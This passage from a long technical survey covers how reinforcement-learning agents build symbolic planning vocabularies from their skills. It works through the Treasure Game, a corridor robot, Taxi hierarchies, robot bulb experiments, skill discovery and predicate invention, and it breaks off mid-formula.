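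If the hand-written sets are correct, the plans are guaranteed to work for every random arrangement of the room, because each symbol covers all the arrangements.

### Why learned boundaries failed

Konidaris and colleagues then tried to learn the same sets from data. They ran skills at random in many versions of the Playroom, collected 5,000 positive and negative examples for each set, and trained decision trees on them. The tree for pressing the green button roughly matched "the hand and eye are over the green button, and the light is on", but it placed one boundary for the hand at 0.0459 units from the button instead of the true 0.05.

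An error of 0.004 units is enough to ruin the model. Moving the hand to an object leaves the hand within 0.05 units of it, and interacting with the object requires the hand to be within the same 0.05 units, so the effect set only just fits inside the initiation set. If the agent learns an effect set that is slightly too wide, or an initiation set that is slightly too narrow, in even one variable, the test fails. The agent then concludes that it can never press a button after moving its hand there, although this works every time. More data would shrink the errors but not reliably remove them, because learned boundaries are always approximate.

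The same kind of error matters much less when the robot plans with probabilities. The corridor robot that wrongly put the limit for "open door" at 7.83 m no longer rejects its plan. If "go to door" is equally likely to stop it anywhere between 7.80 and 8.20 m, it estimates that the two skills will chain 92.5% of the time, when the true figure is 100%. Over ten such steps, though, the plan would still always succeed, but the estimate would fall to 46%.

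The agent gets these probabilities by training a classifier on the records of where each skill could start and fitting a distribution to the recorded end states. The rest of the procedure is nearly the same, except that it uses statistical independence instead of set-based independence.

### Learning the Treasure Game

Konidaris and colleagues tested the probabilistic version on the Treasure Game, first publishing the results in 2015 and then including them in the 2018 article. A character moves around a maze of ladders, ledges and doors on a screen of 528 by 528 pixels. It has to find a key, unlock a door, take the treasure behind it and return to the ladder where it started. Two handles control two other doors, only one of which can be open at a time.

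The agent receives nine numbers rather than an image of the screen: the horizontal and vertical positions of the character, key and treasure, the angles of the two handles, and the state of the lock. It also has nine ready-made skills: walking left or right to the next obstacle or point of interest, climbing up or down a ladder, dropping off a ledge to the left or right, jumping left or right, and interacting with whatever is in front of it.

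The agent collected data by running 100 randomly chosen skills in a row, 40 times, for 4,000 executions in total. Partitioning divided the nine skills into 39 cases. "Jump left", for example, has one case for jumping onto a block in the middle of the screen and another for jumping from that block to a ledge, which succeeds 53% of the time. "Interact" has five cases, one for the lock and four for the handles. Handles are programmed to move all the way over 80% of the time, and in one case the agent estimated this chance at 79.5%.

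The agent then grouped its nine variables into 7 factors and created 30 symbols:

| Factor | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Character's horizontal position | 10 |
| Character's vertical position | 9 |
| Angle of first handle | 2 |
| Angle of second handle | 2 |
| Key's position (both coordinates) | 3 |
| Lock | 2 |
| Treasure's position (both coordinates) | 2 |

The two coordinates of the key form a single factor because they change together. The character's coordinates are separate factors, since walking changes one and climbing changes the other. With one symbol per factor, there are 4,320 combinations, many of which can't occur in the game.

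The agent wrote its operators in PPDDL, a version of PDDL with probabilistic effects. For each relevant combination of symbols, it drew 100 random samples from the corresponding distribution to estimate the probability that each case could run. It dropped rules with an estimated probability below 5% and treated anything above 95% as certain, which also hid many small learning errors. PPDDL has no probabilistic preconditions, so Konidaris and colleagues added a symbol, "notfailed", that every rule requires. If a rule has a 10% chance of being impossible to run, it makes "notfailed" false with probability 10%, which ends the plan.

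The result was 345 rules. One of them describes the jump from the central block. Its preconditions are two symbols that together place the character on top of the block, and its two possible outcomes have different symbols for the character's height. The expected cost is about 36 for landing on the ledge and about 62 for falling to the floor. Falling has the higher cost because the agent has to wait for the character to finish falling.

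A standard probabilistic planner, mGPT, quickly found plans for the game using these rules. It needed 35 ms to plan how to get the key (at least 14 skills), 64 ms for the treasure (26 skills) and 181 ms for the whole task (42 skills). Carrying out those 42 skills takes about 3,800 low-level actions. Konidaris and colleagues report planning times for the game, but not how often the agent brought the treasure home when it followed the plans.

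Many of the 345 rules describe situations that can't arise. For example, the top level of the maze has only one open space, which contains the topmost ladder, so the agent could climb down every time it was that high up. It learned that being high up is enough to climb down, and more or less ignored its horizontal position. It then wrote rules for climbing down from places at the same height that are solid concrete.

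Konidaris and colleagues regard these rules as over-generalisations that the agent would soon correct if it could reach the places they describe. This seems right for planning, since a rule has no effect if no sequence of other rules satisfies its preconditions. But the rules would matter if the game changed. If someone removed the concrete, the agent would expect ladders where there are none. Anyone reading the rules to learn how the game works would also have to work out which to ignore.

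By 2018, Konidaris and colleagues had published a hand-built model of the Playroom and two learned models, one of the Treasure Game and one for a mobile robot that moved a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler.

### Choosing which skills to try

Random exploration is wasteful, especially on a robot, where each run of a skill may take a minute and wear down the hardware. It also tends to keep the agent near its starting point. In the Treasure Game, an agent that chooses skills at random rarely gets the key, so it rarely learns anything about the lock or the treasure.

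Andersen and Konidaris address this by having the agent rebuild its model after every skill execution and use the model to decide what to try next. Their version of the procedure is fast enough for this because it creates the symbols first. For each factor, it clusters all the values the agent has seen and makes each cluster a symbol. It then translates the records into symbols and partitions them, merging symbolic states from which a skill has similar effects.

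The result is a probability distribution H over possible models, which reflects what the agent doesn't yet know. To measure this uncertainty, Andersen and Konidaris use

σ_H = E[K(h, E[H])],

where h is a model drawn at random from H, E[H] is the average model, and K measures how far apart two models' predictions are (it adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, over all preconditions and effects). If all the plausible models agree, σ_H is close to zero. The agent simulates many possible sequences of skills and picks the first skill of a sequence that should reduce σ_H the most. It also gives a large bonus to sequences that might produce a transition it has never seen, and in practice this bonus dominates the choice.

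They tested the method on the Treasure Game and on a game with a spaceship and four asteroids. The ship has six skills for moving around an asteroid or flying to another one, and the procedure finds one symbol for each of the 35 asteroid faces where the ship can stop. Flights to a higher-numbered asteroid crash half the time, which sends the ship back to the start, beside asteroid 1. Agents that explored at random and agents that always picked the skill they had tried least often in their current symbolic state spent most of their time around asteroid 1 and rarely reached asteroid 4.

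In both games, these simpler strategies needed two to three times as many skill executions to observe the same number of possible transitions. In the Treasure Game, they had not obtained the treasure after 200 executions. Andersen and Konidaris ran each strategy 100 times, so the difference is unlikely to be luck, but they tested two small games and chose different clustering settings for each game.

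The experiment also shows that an agent's vocabulary at any moment depends on what it has tried as well as on its skills. An agent that has never picked up the treasure has no records from which to make a symbol for having it, even if its skills would let it pick the treasure up.

### What later systems changed

The 2018 procedure makes symbols for one environment, with no slots for objects. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot, which would have to learn separately about picking up every object in every room. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* reduces this repeated learning by describing the world from the agent's point of view. In ten levels of the Treasure Game, the agent sees the nine positions on and around it and what it is carrying. From this it learns a general rule that if there is a ladder below, climbing down leaves it standing on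 the ground beneath the ladder. The rule carries over to new levels, but it doesn't specify which patch of ground, so the agent still has to learn location labels for each level and attach them to the rule. *SkillWrapper* goes further and learns predicates with slots for objects.

Another limitation is that somebody had to choose the nine variables in the Treasure Game. If the agent had received pixels instead, almost every skill would have changed a different set of pixels, and grouping them into factors would not have been useful. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) addresses this by training a neural network to find variables that the agent can control independently, based on how different actions change the predicted next state. In pixel versions of three simple grid worlds, including one with a key and a door, it recovered variables that matched those an expert had designed. These worlds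 are much simpler than a camera's view of a kitchen.

The nine skills were also given in advance. *Option Discovery for Autonomous Generation of Symbolic Knowledge* (2022) extends the original software with a module that discovers skills in the Treasure Game, starting only from basic movements. It leaves the tuning of the clustering and learning methods to future work, so people still make some of the choices that shape the symbols. In *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems*, Sartor, Oddi and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that repeatedly discovers skills, explores with them, and builds a PPDDL model using the 2018 procedure. The agent then plans with the model to reach less familiar states, where it is more likely to discover further skills. It updates the model each time, so its vocabulary can change whenever its skills do.

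## What happens to the concepts when the skills change

In the key and lock example, Konidaris and colleagues kept the skills the same and changed the world. A more direct test of whether skills shape concepts is to keep the world the same, change the skills, and see whether the vocabulary has to change too.

### A third skill in the corridor

In a simple first case, the corridor robot again has two skills, "go to door" and "open door". "Open door" can still start anywhere between 7.50 and 8.50 m. "Go to door" now stops between 7.80 and 8.00 m if the robot comes from the west (anywhere below the 8-metre mark), and between 8.05 and 8.20 m if it comes from the east. The robot can open the door from either stopping place, so the single symbol "at the door" is still enough.

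This corridor has always had a charger on the wall beside the door, but the robot had no way to use it. An engineer now adds a third skill, "dock with charger", which the robot can start only between 7.70 and 8.02 m. In this example, neither docking nor opening the door moves the robot along the corridor.

| Next skill | Where it can start | Works after arriving from the west? | Works after arriving from the east? |
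|---|---|---|---|
| Go to door | anywhere | yes | yes |
| Open door | 7.50–8.50 m | yes | yes |
| Dock with charger | 7.70–8.02 m | yes | no |

"Go to door" behaves exactly as it did before, but because of the last row it no longer meets the weak subgoal condition.

If the robot keeps its single symbol, it will misjudge plans. If it plans with sets, it rejects "go to door, dock with charger" from 2 m, although the plan always works from there. If it plans with probabilities and has approached the door equally often from each side, it gives the plan a 50% chance of success wherever it starts, although the actual chance is 100% from the west and 0% from the east.

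So "at the door" has to split into something like "just west of the door" and "just east of the door", and "go to door" becomes two cases. Docking requires the robot to be just west of the door. Opening the door works on either side, but an operator's preconditions must all be true together, so the robot now needs two operators for opening it that differ only in which side the robot is on.

The change also affects positions far from the door. The robot could previously treat 2 m and 9 m alike because the same plans ran from both. Now it can reach the charger from 2 m but not from 9 m. If positions are grouped by which plans are certain to run from them, the original corridor had two groups. With the third skill there are six, divided at 7.50, 7.70, 8.00, 8.02 and 8.50 m. The smallest is 2 cm long. A robot at 8.01 m can dock immediately, but if it runs "go to door" first, it will stop at 8.05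 m or beyond and be unable to dock. A robot that plans only from the places where its own skills leave it can ignore most of these distinctions and manage with two groups.

Konidaris wrote in 2015 that "adding new high-level skills must result in a new representation". The planner does need a new operator, and often a symbol for whatever the new skill changes, but the robot won't always have to redraw the distinctions it already makes. If docking could start anywhere between 7.60 and 8.40 m, both stopping places would work, and "at the door" would not have to be split. The engineer could also avoid the split by retraining "go to door" so that it always stops short of 8.00 m.

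Adding a skill never makes an existing distinction unnecessary, because the agent can still run all its old plans and still needs every distinction they required. To plan with fewer concepts, an agent has to stop planning with some of its skills.

### Coarser skills and fewer concepts

Konidaris proposes a systematic way to do this, which he calls the skill-symbol loop. The agent builds a vocabulary for its current skills, combines those skills into coarser ones, and then builds a new vocabulary for the coarser skills alone. It can repeat the process, adding a level on top each time. A state at one level stands for a set of states at the level below.

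His first example is a robot that moves an apple between two boxes. It starts with five motor skills. Two move the gripper above one box or the other, "pregrasp" puts the gripper around the apple like a cage, "grasp" closes the gripper firmly, and "release" drops the apple. The robot can grasp only after pregrasping, so it needs a symbol for "pregrasped".

In the next round, the robot detects that grasp always follows pregrasp and replaces the two with a single skill, "grab apple". No skill now starts or ends halfway through a grasp, so the robot no longer uses the symbol "pregrasped". In the last round, the robot combines all its skills into one, "swap apple", which moves the apple from whichever box it is in to the other. Two symbols remain, "apple in box 1" and "apple in box 2".

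If the robot had kept pregrasp and grasp alongside "grab apple" instead of replacing them, it would still need to know whether it had pregrasped the apple. The two remaining symbols depend on the goals as well as the skills. "Swap apple" can presumably always run, so a robot that only had to judge whether its plans could run wouldn't need to know where the apple was. This robot needs to know because someone may want the apple in a particular box.

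Konidaris gives measurements for Taxi, a standard test problem, but not for the apple task. In Taxi, a taxi moves one square at a time on a 5-by-5 grid with a few walls and four depots, and it can pick up a passenger and put them down. The problem has 650 detailed states, with 25 × 25 combinations of taxi and passenger positions when the passenger is outside the taxi and 25 more when the passenger is inside.

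For the first level, he replaced the single-square moves with four skills that each drive to a depot, and kept the actions for picking up and putting down the passenger. Each driving skill needs two cases, because driving moves the passenger only if the passenger is on board. The taxi now stops only at depots, so 20 states are left, 4 × 4 when the passenger is outside and 4 when they are inside. For the second level, he used four skills that each fetch the passenger and deliver them to a particular depot. That leaves 4 states, one for each place the passenger can be.

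The agent looks for the highest level at which it can express a task. The abstract starting states must cover every situation in which the task might begin, and the abstract goal states must lie entirely inside the goal. If it can't find a match or a plan at one level, it tries the level below. Konidaris timed three tasks, averaged over 100 runs each:

| Task | Level that answered it | Full hierarchy | Same skills, original states | Single-square moves only |
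|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the passenger from the blue depot to the red one | 4 states | under 1 ms | 770 ms | 1,423 ms |
| The same start, but with the taxi's final depot specified | 20 states | 11 ms | 1,011 ms | 1,767 ms |
| Leave the passenger on a square that is not a depot | 650 states | 1,343 ms | 1,174 ms | 1,315 ms |

The fourth column is the most informative because it separates the effect of the skills from that of the concepts. Giving the agent driving skills without changing its states cut planning time by a little under half on the first two tasks. Merging the states as well cut it to under 1 ms on the first task and 11 ms on the second. The planner used dynamic programming, which works through the whole set of states, so it probably benefits more from a smaller set than a more selective planner would.

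The agent can't plan the second task at the four-state level because those states don't record where the taxi is. It can't plan the third at either upper level. The taxi can put a passenger down anywhere, but it can drive only to depots, so no abstract state has the passenger on any other square. The agent must plan with the original 650 states, and the time it spends ruling out the upper levels makes it about 2% slower than an agent with no hierarchy.

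Konidaris designed all the Taxi skills by hand, and he chose depots as the destinations because he expected every task to start and end at one. That choice determines the number of first-level states, even though the world stays the same. If the taxi has skills for driving to n squares, there are n² states with the passenger outside and n with the passenger inside, or n² + n in total. Four depots give 20. Adding a skill for driving to the square in the third task would give 30, and the agent could then plan that task at the first level. A driving skill for each of the 25 squares would give 650 states again, with no simplification.

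Konidaris doesn't recommend adding as many levels as possible, because the agent takes time to check each one. A level saves time overall only if it is much smaller than the one below and solves a good share of the tasks. The agent also loses time when it can express a task at some level but can't find a plan there, so he suggests choosing skills that let it get from every likely start to every likely goal at that level.

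### Bulbs that the robot couldn't switch off

A robot that learns its own skills may end up with a less convenient set. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues, 2019) connected GRAIL, a skill-learning system, to the 2018 procedure for building symbols. GRAIL explores without an assigned task. When it causes an interesting event, it stores the event as a goal and practises a separate skill for achieving it, prioritising the practice that will raise its overall reliability fastest. The version in this study also predicts which starting situations each skill will succeed from, and these predictions give the agent its examples of initiation sets.

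Oddi and colleagues tested a humanoid robot on a row of six bulbs that could light up when the robot touched them. They set up three versions with different rules and examined the resulting symbols and operators. They also compared two ways of describing the learned sets of states. The first was C4.5, a standard decision-tree method that uses only as many variables as it needs to separate positive from negative examples. The second, their own, uses the range of values that each relevant variable had in the positive examples.

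In the first version, each bulb from the second to the fifth lights only if the one before it is on. Touching the sixth lights it and switches all the others off. The decision trees gave six symbols, one for each bulb being on. The range method gave eleven, because it added symbols for the first five bulbs being off. The trees did not produce these because "the sixth bulb is on" was enough to identify the situations that follow touching the sixth bulb. Both sets of symbols worked in a planner, but the smaller set could not express the goal of having the first bulb off, even though the robot had a skill that switched it off.

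In the second version, touching the first bulb lights both the first and the second. The decision tree described this effect using the first bulb alone. The skill's mask showed that the second bulb also changed, but the effects included no symbol for its new value. The symbol-building procedure therefore produced an operator that made "second bulb on" false, when the bulb actually came on. The range method represented this effect correctly.

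In the third version, the first bulb lights only if the second is off. The environment sometimes switches the bulbs off, but none of the robot's skills does. Neither method produced a symbol for a bulb being off, so neither model recorded the condition for lighting the first bulb. The robot had examples of this condition in its records, and by the argument about initiation sets it had to distinguish whether the second bulb was on or off. But the procedure makes symbols only from the effects of skills, so it made none for a bulb being off. The form of PDDL that Oddi and colleagues used also ruled out writing the condition as "second bulb not on". A notation that allowed this could have expressed the condition with the symbols the robot already had.

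The range method made a different mistake in this version. It required the second bulb to be on before the robot could light the fourth, although only the third needed to be. Since the method keeps whatever the successful examples have in common, the second bulb must have been on in all of them.

Adding a skill for switching bulbs off may be what gives the robot the concept "off". This fits the way the procedure works, but the rules of the world also changed between the first and third versions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the new skill. The study also can't show what happens to symbols when skills are learned badly, because Oddi and colleagues used data from a skill only once it had stopped failing, and assumed a world without chance. They found that even fully reliable skills can produce wrong operators if the agent describes their effects poorly.

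### Where discovered skills stop

An algorithm that discovers skills needs a rule for deciding which outcomes are worth reaching. Since symbols come from the places where skills end, this rule affects what the agent can later describe.

The rule in *Option Discovery for Autonomous Generation of Symbolic Knowledge* is a simple example. The agent in the Treasure Game starts with five basic actions: moving 2 to 4 pixels up, down, left or right, and interacting with a nearby object. It forms a skill by repeating one action until another becomes available or it can't continue. For instance, it walks right until it reaches a ladder, and "walk right until you can go up" becomes a skill. The agent ignores the option of turning back, since it can do that nearly everywhere.

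With this rule, skills end beside ladders, objects and walls, so the symbols describe those places. A spot halfway along an empty corridor gets no symbol. The rule suits planning well because it stops the agent exactly where its available actions change. It would be less suitable if something important happened in the middle of a corridor without making a new action available.

Other methods look for states that are new to the agent, that lead to reward, or that increase its control over its surroundings. Some methods start from concepts the agent already has. *Learning Temporally Extended Skills in Continuous Domains as Symbolic Actions for Planning* (2022), for example, trains skills to bring about different values of given symbols. Klissarov and colleagues warn that if skills don't fit the structure of the problem, they can slow learning down or lead to very bad exploration.

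### Reaching a whole state or a few features

Once an algorithm has found an interesting outcome, it has to determine how much of that outcome the skill should reproduce. Suppose a robot happens to pick up a cup from a cluttered table and has to learn to do it again. It could aim for a state that matches the original exactly, including the positions of the other objects. But if there are three other objects, each in one of five places, there are 125 versions of "cup in hand", and the robot would need a separate skill for each.

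According to Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, most existing skill-discovery methods have this problem. Their alternative has the agent work out which features made an outcome interesting and aim only for those:

1. The agent explores and estimates how novel each state is. It looks for a sharp peak in novelty and compares the most novel state with dull ones from around the same time.
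2. It divides the image into candidate features, such as a key or the player's character.
3. It estimates how much each feature contributed to the peak. In the simpler version, it swaps one feature at a time for its counterpart in the dull state and checks whether the novelty drops.
4. It builds a test that checks only the features that mattered. The test passes in state s if D(h(s_N), h(s)) < ξ, where s_N is the novel state, h picks out the chosen features, D measures how different they are, and ξ is a threshold.
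5. It trains a skill to make the test pass.

The test in step 4 is already a symbol, so here the concept and the skill appear together. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, one test passed whenever the player had the sword near two skulls, and another whenever the player was in a certain part of the screen, in any room. A typical test passed in about 71 states. Some tests were strangely specific, such as picking up a key with exactly one life left.

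Bagaria and colleagues compared this method with an otherwise identical version whose tests required the whole image to match, pixel by pixel, and with two agents without skills, one of which explored by seeking novelty. The few-feature agent had the best final score in all three test worlds: a set of rooms with a key and a locked door, a larger Taxi problem shown as images, and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The whole-image agent beat the novelty-seeking one in the rooms with the key but did worse than it in the other two worlds.

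That comparison mixes two effects, because an agent that rarely reaches its subgoals also explores less and finds fewer good ones. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which they gave both agents the same fixed collection of novel states and let each build its own tests from them. Averaged over four runs, the whole-image agent scored 0 and the few-feature agent about 1,100. This is strong evidence that the choice of features made the difference in that game. Matching every pixel is probably so hard that the agent almost never succeeds, which leaves it hardly any signal to learn from.

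The symbol-building procedure would also produce very different symbols from the two kinds of skill. A skill that sets every variable to a particular value puts them all into a single factor, so its symbol describes an entire situation and the agent can't combine it with others. A skill that targets two features could contribute a symbol for just those two. However, a skill may still change features it ignores. A player may lose a life on the way to the sword, and the test for "sword near skulls" will pass anyway. If the agent later needs that life, it will have to record the loss as an effect of the skill. Bagaria and colleagues haven't tested how well such skills work with a symbolic planner. Their agent picks its next skill by weighing expected reward and novelty, and they suggest model-based planning as a next step.

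The agent also relies on existing tools to determine what counts as a feature. In the two simpler worlds, it used a standard algorithm that finds outlines. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it used Segment Anything, a pretrained model that divides images into objects. Bagaria and colleagues note that these tools favour features that correspond to objects. Some of the resulting skills have goals the agent can't control, such as the position of a moving enemy.

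### Keeping only the distinctions that affect control

After choosing features, we still have to decide when two values of a feature differ enough to matter. Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, base this decision on the agent's control problem. Their agent has two levels. The high level chooses an option, which here is a vector describing what to achieve over the next few steps, and the low level chooses motor commands to achieve it. A neural network, the encoder φ, learns to turn the current state and a target state into such a vector. The options have no names or sharp boundaries, so the work is more about which distinctions an agent needs than about symbols.

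An encoder can go wrong by merging too much or too little. HIQL, an earlier system, learns its options from a single estimate of how good each situation is. Two targets equally far away in opposite directions can then get the same vector, even though the robot has to move differently to reach them. SHARSA uses the whole target state as the option, so "two metres further on" is a different option at every point in a maze. OPAL encodes the actions, so two routes to the same place count as different.

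Wibault and colleagues call an encoder control-sufficient if it never merges targets that require different actions. For a current state s and two targets g and g′ within reach, they write this as

φ(s, g) = φ(s, g′) ⇒ Π*(s, g) = Π*(s, g′),

where Π*(s, g) is the set of best actions in s for reaching g. The standard for planning with fixed skills depended on which plans could run. Here two targets have to be kept apart if the robot should move differently to reach them.

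Wibault and colleagues train the encoder with two Q functions, which estimate how good each action is in a given state for reaching a given goal. The low-level Q function takes the option as its goal. It can't be accurate if the encoder merges targets that require different motor commands, so training pushes those targets apart. They prove that an encoder is control-sufficient if this Q function is exactly right. The high-level Q function takes the option as its action. Separating options that serve the final goal equally well doesn't make it more accurate, so training tends to merge them, though this isn't guaranteed.

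They tested the method on 11 simulated tasks involving walking robots, robot arms and puzzles. It succeeded in 54% of trials on average, compared with 49% for the next best system. A more informative comparison is with a version that chose actions the same way but used whole target states as options, which averaged 47%. Results varied widely between tasks. The new method was best on four of the 11, including a maze for a humanoid robot, where it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 44% for the whole-state version. On one puzzle it succeeded 72% of the time, while an agent with no hierarchy always succeeded.

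Wibault and colleagues also trained the encoder with each Q function alone:

| Task | Both Q functions | Low-level only | High-level only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a giant maze | 68% | 38% | 69% |
| Robot arm with two cubes | 70% | 70% | 47% |

In the maze, the agent did badly without the pressure to merge. With the cubes, it did badly without the pressure to keep targets apart, perhaps because the encoder gradually lost details that matter for fine manipulation but matter little for the overall plan. One of the two Q functions was enough in each task, but not the same one.

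The two levels also learned to rely on different parts of the same state. Wibault and colleagues measured how much each network's output depended on slow-changing quantities, such as position in the maze, and on fast-changing ones. Slow-changing quantities accounted for 88% of the variation in the high-level value estimate in the ant maze and 74% in the cube task. Fast-changing quantities accounted for 59% of the variation in the low-level policy's output in the ant maze and 77% in the cube task. The high level chooses among options and the low level among motor commands, so a single agent in one world summarized its situation differently for different sets of actions.

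### Two repertoires in one world

The cleanest test would be to give two agents different learned skills in the same world, let each build its own symbols, and compare the two sets of symbols. A brief search found no such experiments.

The closest case comes from the Treasure Game. Konidaris and colleagues gave their agent nine ready-made skills and obtained 345 rules. The agent in *Option Discovery for Autonomous Generation of Symbolic Knowledge* discovered 11 skills on its own, and the same basic procedure turned them into 1,528 operators. A planner could use either model to find a way to fetch the treasure and bring it home, in 42 steps with the ready-made skills and 33 with the discovered ones.

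The second model has more than four times as many operators, but it's hard to say how much of the increase comes from the skills, because the number of operators also depends on how much data the agent collected and how finely it clustered that data. The later study doesn't report how many symbols or factors the agent found, so there is no way to compare what the two vocabularies can describe.

A proper comparison would change only the skills and keep the amount of data and the clustering settings the same. It would also need a better measure than the number of symbols, since two vocabularies of equal size can divide the world differently. Researchers could sample many pairs of states and check which pairs each vocabulary separates. In the corridor, the vocabularies of the two-skill and three-skill robots would give the same result for most pairs near the door, but different results for pairs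 such as 7.90 and 8.10 m. Researchers would also have to train several agents with the same skills to see how much their vocabularies differ by chance.

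## What besides the skills decides the vocabulary

A complementary test is to keep the skills the same and see whether the vocabulary can still vary. Konidaris's 2015 paper claims that building the representation involves "no degrees of freedom or design choices", which implies that the vocabulary can't vary.

In the idealised setting of that paper, this is nearly right. If the agent knows every skill's exact initiation set and effect set, it can name each set, and little is left to decide. But just before making the claim, Konidaris lets the agent either assign every skill the same cost or use the average reward it has observed for each one, and the two options may rank the same plans differently. He also takes the state variables, the goals and the exact sets as given, whereas a real agent gets the variables and goals from people and has to estimate the sets from data.

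### Maps and surroundings

James, Rosman and Konidaris change the state variables in *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*. In one of their examples, a simulated robot in a building has four skills. "Clockwise" and "anticlockwise" move it from one junction to the next, "outward" takes it down a corridor to a dead end, and "inward" brings it back.

If the robot describes its state with map coordinates, the 2018 procedure produces symbols for particular places. Moving the whole building ten metres east would make all of them useless. If the robot uses only what it can see around it, such as nearby walls and windows, the procedure produces three symbols that would still apply after the move: a junction with a window, a junction with a wall, and a dead end.

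In the local view, all the dead ends look alike, but "inward" leads from some of them to a window junction and from others to a wall junction. The robot therefore records a 50% chance of each outcome, although the outcome is certain from any particular dead end.

This confusion doesn't affect which skills can run. The robot can go clockwise, anticlockwise or outward from either kind of junction, and it can only go inward from a dead end. Two symbols, "junction" and "dead end", would be enough if the robot only had to judge whether its plans could run. It needs to know which junction it is at only when someone sends it to a particular place. The two-symbol, three-symbol and place-by-place vocabularies are equally good for working out which skills can follow which, but whether that is enough depends on the robot's goals.

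James, Rosman and Konidaris restore the missing information with location labels that the robot learns for each environment. "Dead end" becomes "dead end at place X", and the robot counts how often each skill takes it from one label to another. For example, it might learn that going anticlockwise from place 5 leads to place 2. They prove that the local symbols, the labels and a test for the goal on the map are together enough to calculate the probability that any plan will run.

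To measure how much experience the agent saves by reusing the local symbols, the researchers tested it in ten levels of the Treasure Game and ten versions of Rod-and-Block, a task in which a rod slides along a track and rotates to get past obstacles. In each new task, the agent collected data until its model gave the best two-skill plans an average probability above 0.75.

| Domain | Skill executions needed for the first task | Needed later |
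|---|---|---|
| Rod-and-Block | about 600 | about 330 after two tasks |
| Treasure Game | about 1,600 | about 900 after four tasks, 700 after seven |

The agent still needs hundreds of executions per task because it explores at random and must visit every relevant place at least once to label it. The accuracy threshold is also fairly low. If errors built up at the same rate over longer plans, a model that barely met the threshold would assign a ten-skill plan a probability of only about 24%.

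### Types of object

A description can also centre on objects. *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022) represents the state as one list of features for the agent and one for each object. The agent can already tell the objects apart, but it doesn't know what they are or which ones are alike.

It starts with the 2018 procedure, which treats every object as unique. It then compares the objects' effect profiles, meaning the effects each skill can have on each object. Suppose there are two doors and a block, and the agent's only skill is opening doors. The skill has the same effect on both doors and none on the block, so the agent puts the doors into one type and the block into another. It can then replace the symbols "door 1 open" and "door 2 open" with one predicate, Open(x), where x can be any door.

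James and colleagues first tried this on Blocks World, a classic planning problem in which a hand picks up, puts down and stacks blocks. With three blocks, partitioning split the three skills into 30 cases and gave 30 operators. Once the agent had worked out that all the blocks belonged to one type, it needed only 6 operators to model the same skills from the same data.

James and colleagues ran their second test in a crafting game with 23 objects. The agent grouped objects by their effect profiles, which depend on what it can do with them, so it didn't recover the designers' categories, such as grass and iron. It put all three workshops into one type because none of its skills could change any of them. But it could build a bridge at only one, so it couldn't predict from the type alone where bridge-building would work. The researchers fixed this by adding the object's identity number to the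 operator's preconditions.

In the video game Minecraft, the agent learned from images of the objects and reused its operators across five levels with different layouts. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* shows the operator for breaking a gold block, which requires the agent to be in front of the block, the block to be whole, and the agent to be at a particular location. The agent has to relearn only the location symbol in each level. Averaged over 80 runs with the levels in random order, the agent needed fewer skill executions for each new level.

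### Planning for reward

With some vocabularies, an agent can predict which plans will run but not which of them is best. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris require a plan to yield as much reward in the real environment as the agent's model predicts.

What the agent has to predict can change the vocabulary completely. Suppose the corridor robot can move only by running a skill that takes it exactly half a metre east, and "open door" still works between 7.50 and 8.50 m. If the robot only has to judge which plans can run, all the boundaries it needs lie at multiples of half a metre, so about twenty stretches of corridor are enough, apart from the points where they meet. But if it has to predict exactly where it will end up, no finite set of symbols is enough. It stops at 2.63 m after starting from 2.13 m, and at 2.64 m after starting from 2.14 m, so it has to store its exact position.

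For cases like this, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris compress each state s into a continuous vector φ(s), and they train the compression to maximise

MI(S′; φ(S), O) + MI(I; φ(S)),

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. S is the state before a skill runs, S′ the state afterwards, O the skill, and I records which skills can start. The first term rewards the network for keeping whatever helps to predict where skills end, and the second for keeping whatever helps to predict which skills can start.

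Their limit on the error from an imperfect compression takes this form. If Q is the true expected reward from running a skill and then following a given policy, and Q̄ is the model's estimate, then

|Q − Q̄| ≤ (δ_R + γ V_max δ_T) ÷ (1 − γ).

Here δ_R is the largest error in predicted reward, δ_T is the largest total difference between predicted and true probabilities, V_max is the largest possible total reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.95, the reward predictions are perfect, and each prediction puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place, so δ_T is 0.02. The limit is then 0.95 × 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 38% of the largest possible total reward. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weak unless the model is very accurate.

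Their experiments show that the skills still strongly influence what the vectors contain. In a pinball game, the agent saw only images, and its skills moved the ball a fixed distance in one direction. The learned vectors held a lot of information about the ball's position and little about its speed. In a maze, a four-legged robot had 29 numbers describing its position and posture, and eight skills for moving in different directions. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris gave the network enough room to keep all 29 numbers, but it mostly kept the robot's position and the orientation of its body. An agent using these compressed vectors presumably couldn't plan for a goal that depended on the angle of one leg.

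### Choosing predicates that make planning fast

In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) choose a vocabulary by how quickly a planner can solve problems with it. Their robot starts with a simulator that predicts exactly what each action will do, the predicates needed to state its goals, 50 to 200 demonstrations of solved tasks, and skills such as picking up a block.

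The robot plans at two levels. It first uses its predicates and operators to find an abstract plan, such as "pick up block 2, stack it on block 3". It then tries to fill in details such as where to grip, and checks each step in the simulator. If this fails, it moves on to the next abstract plan.

The best vocabulary would be the one that makes this whole process fastest, but measuring that for every candidate would take far too long. Silver and colleagues estimate it from the demonstrations instead. For each demonstrated task, the planner generates abstract plans with the candidate predicates, and the chance that a given plan will work is estimated as

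p = (1 − ε) × ε^|n − n*|,

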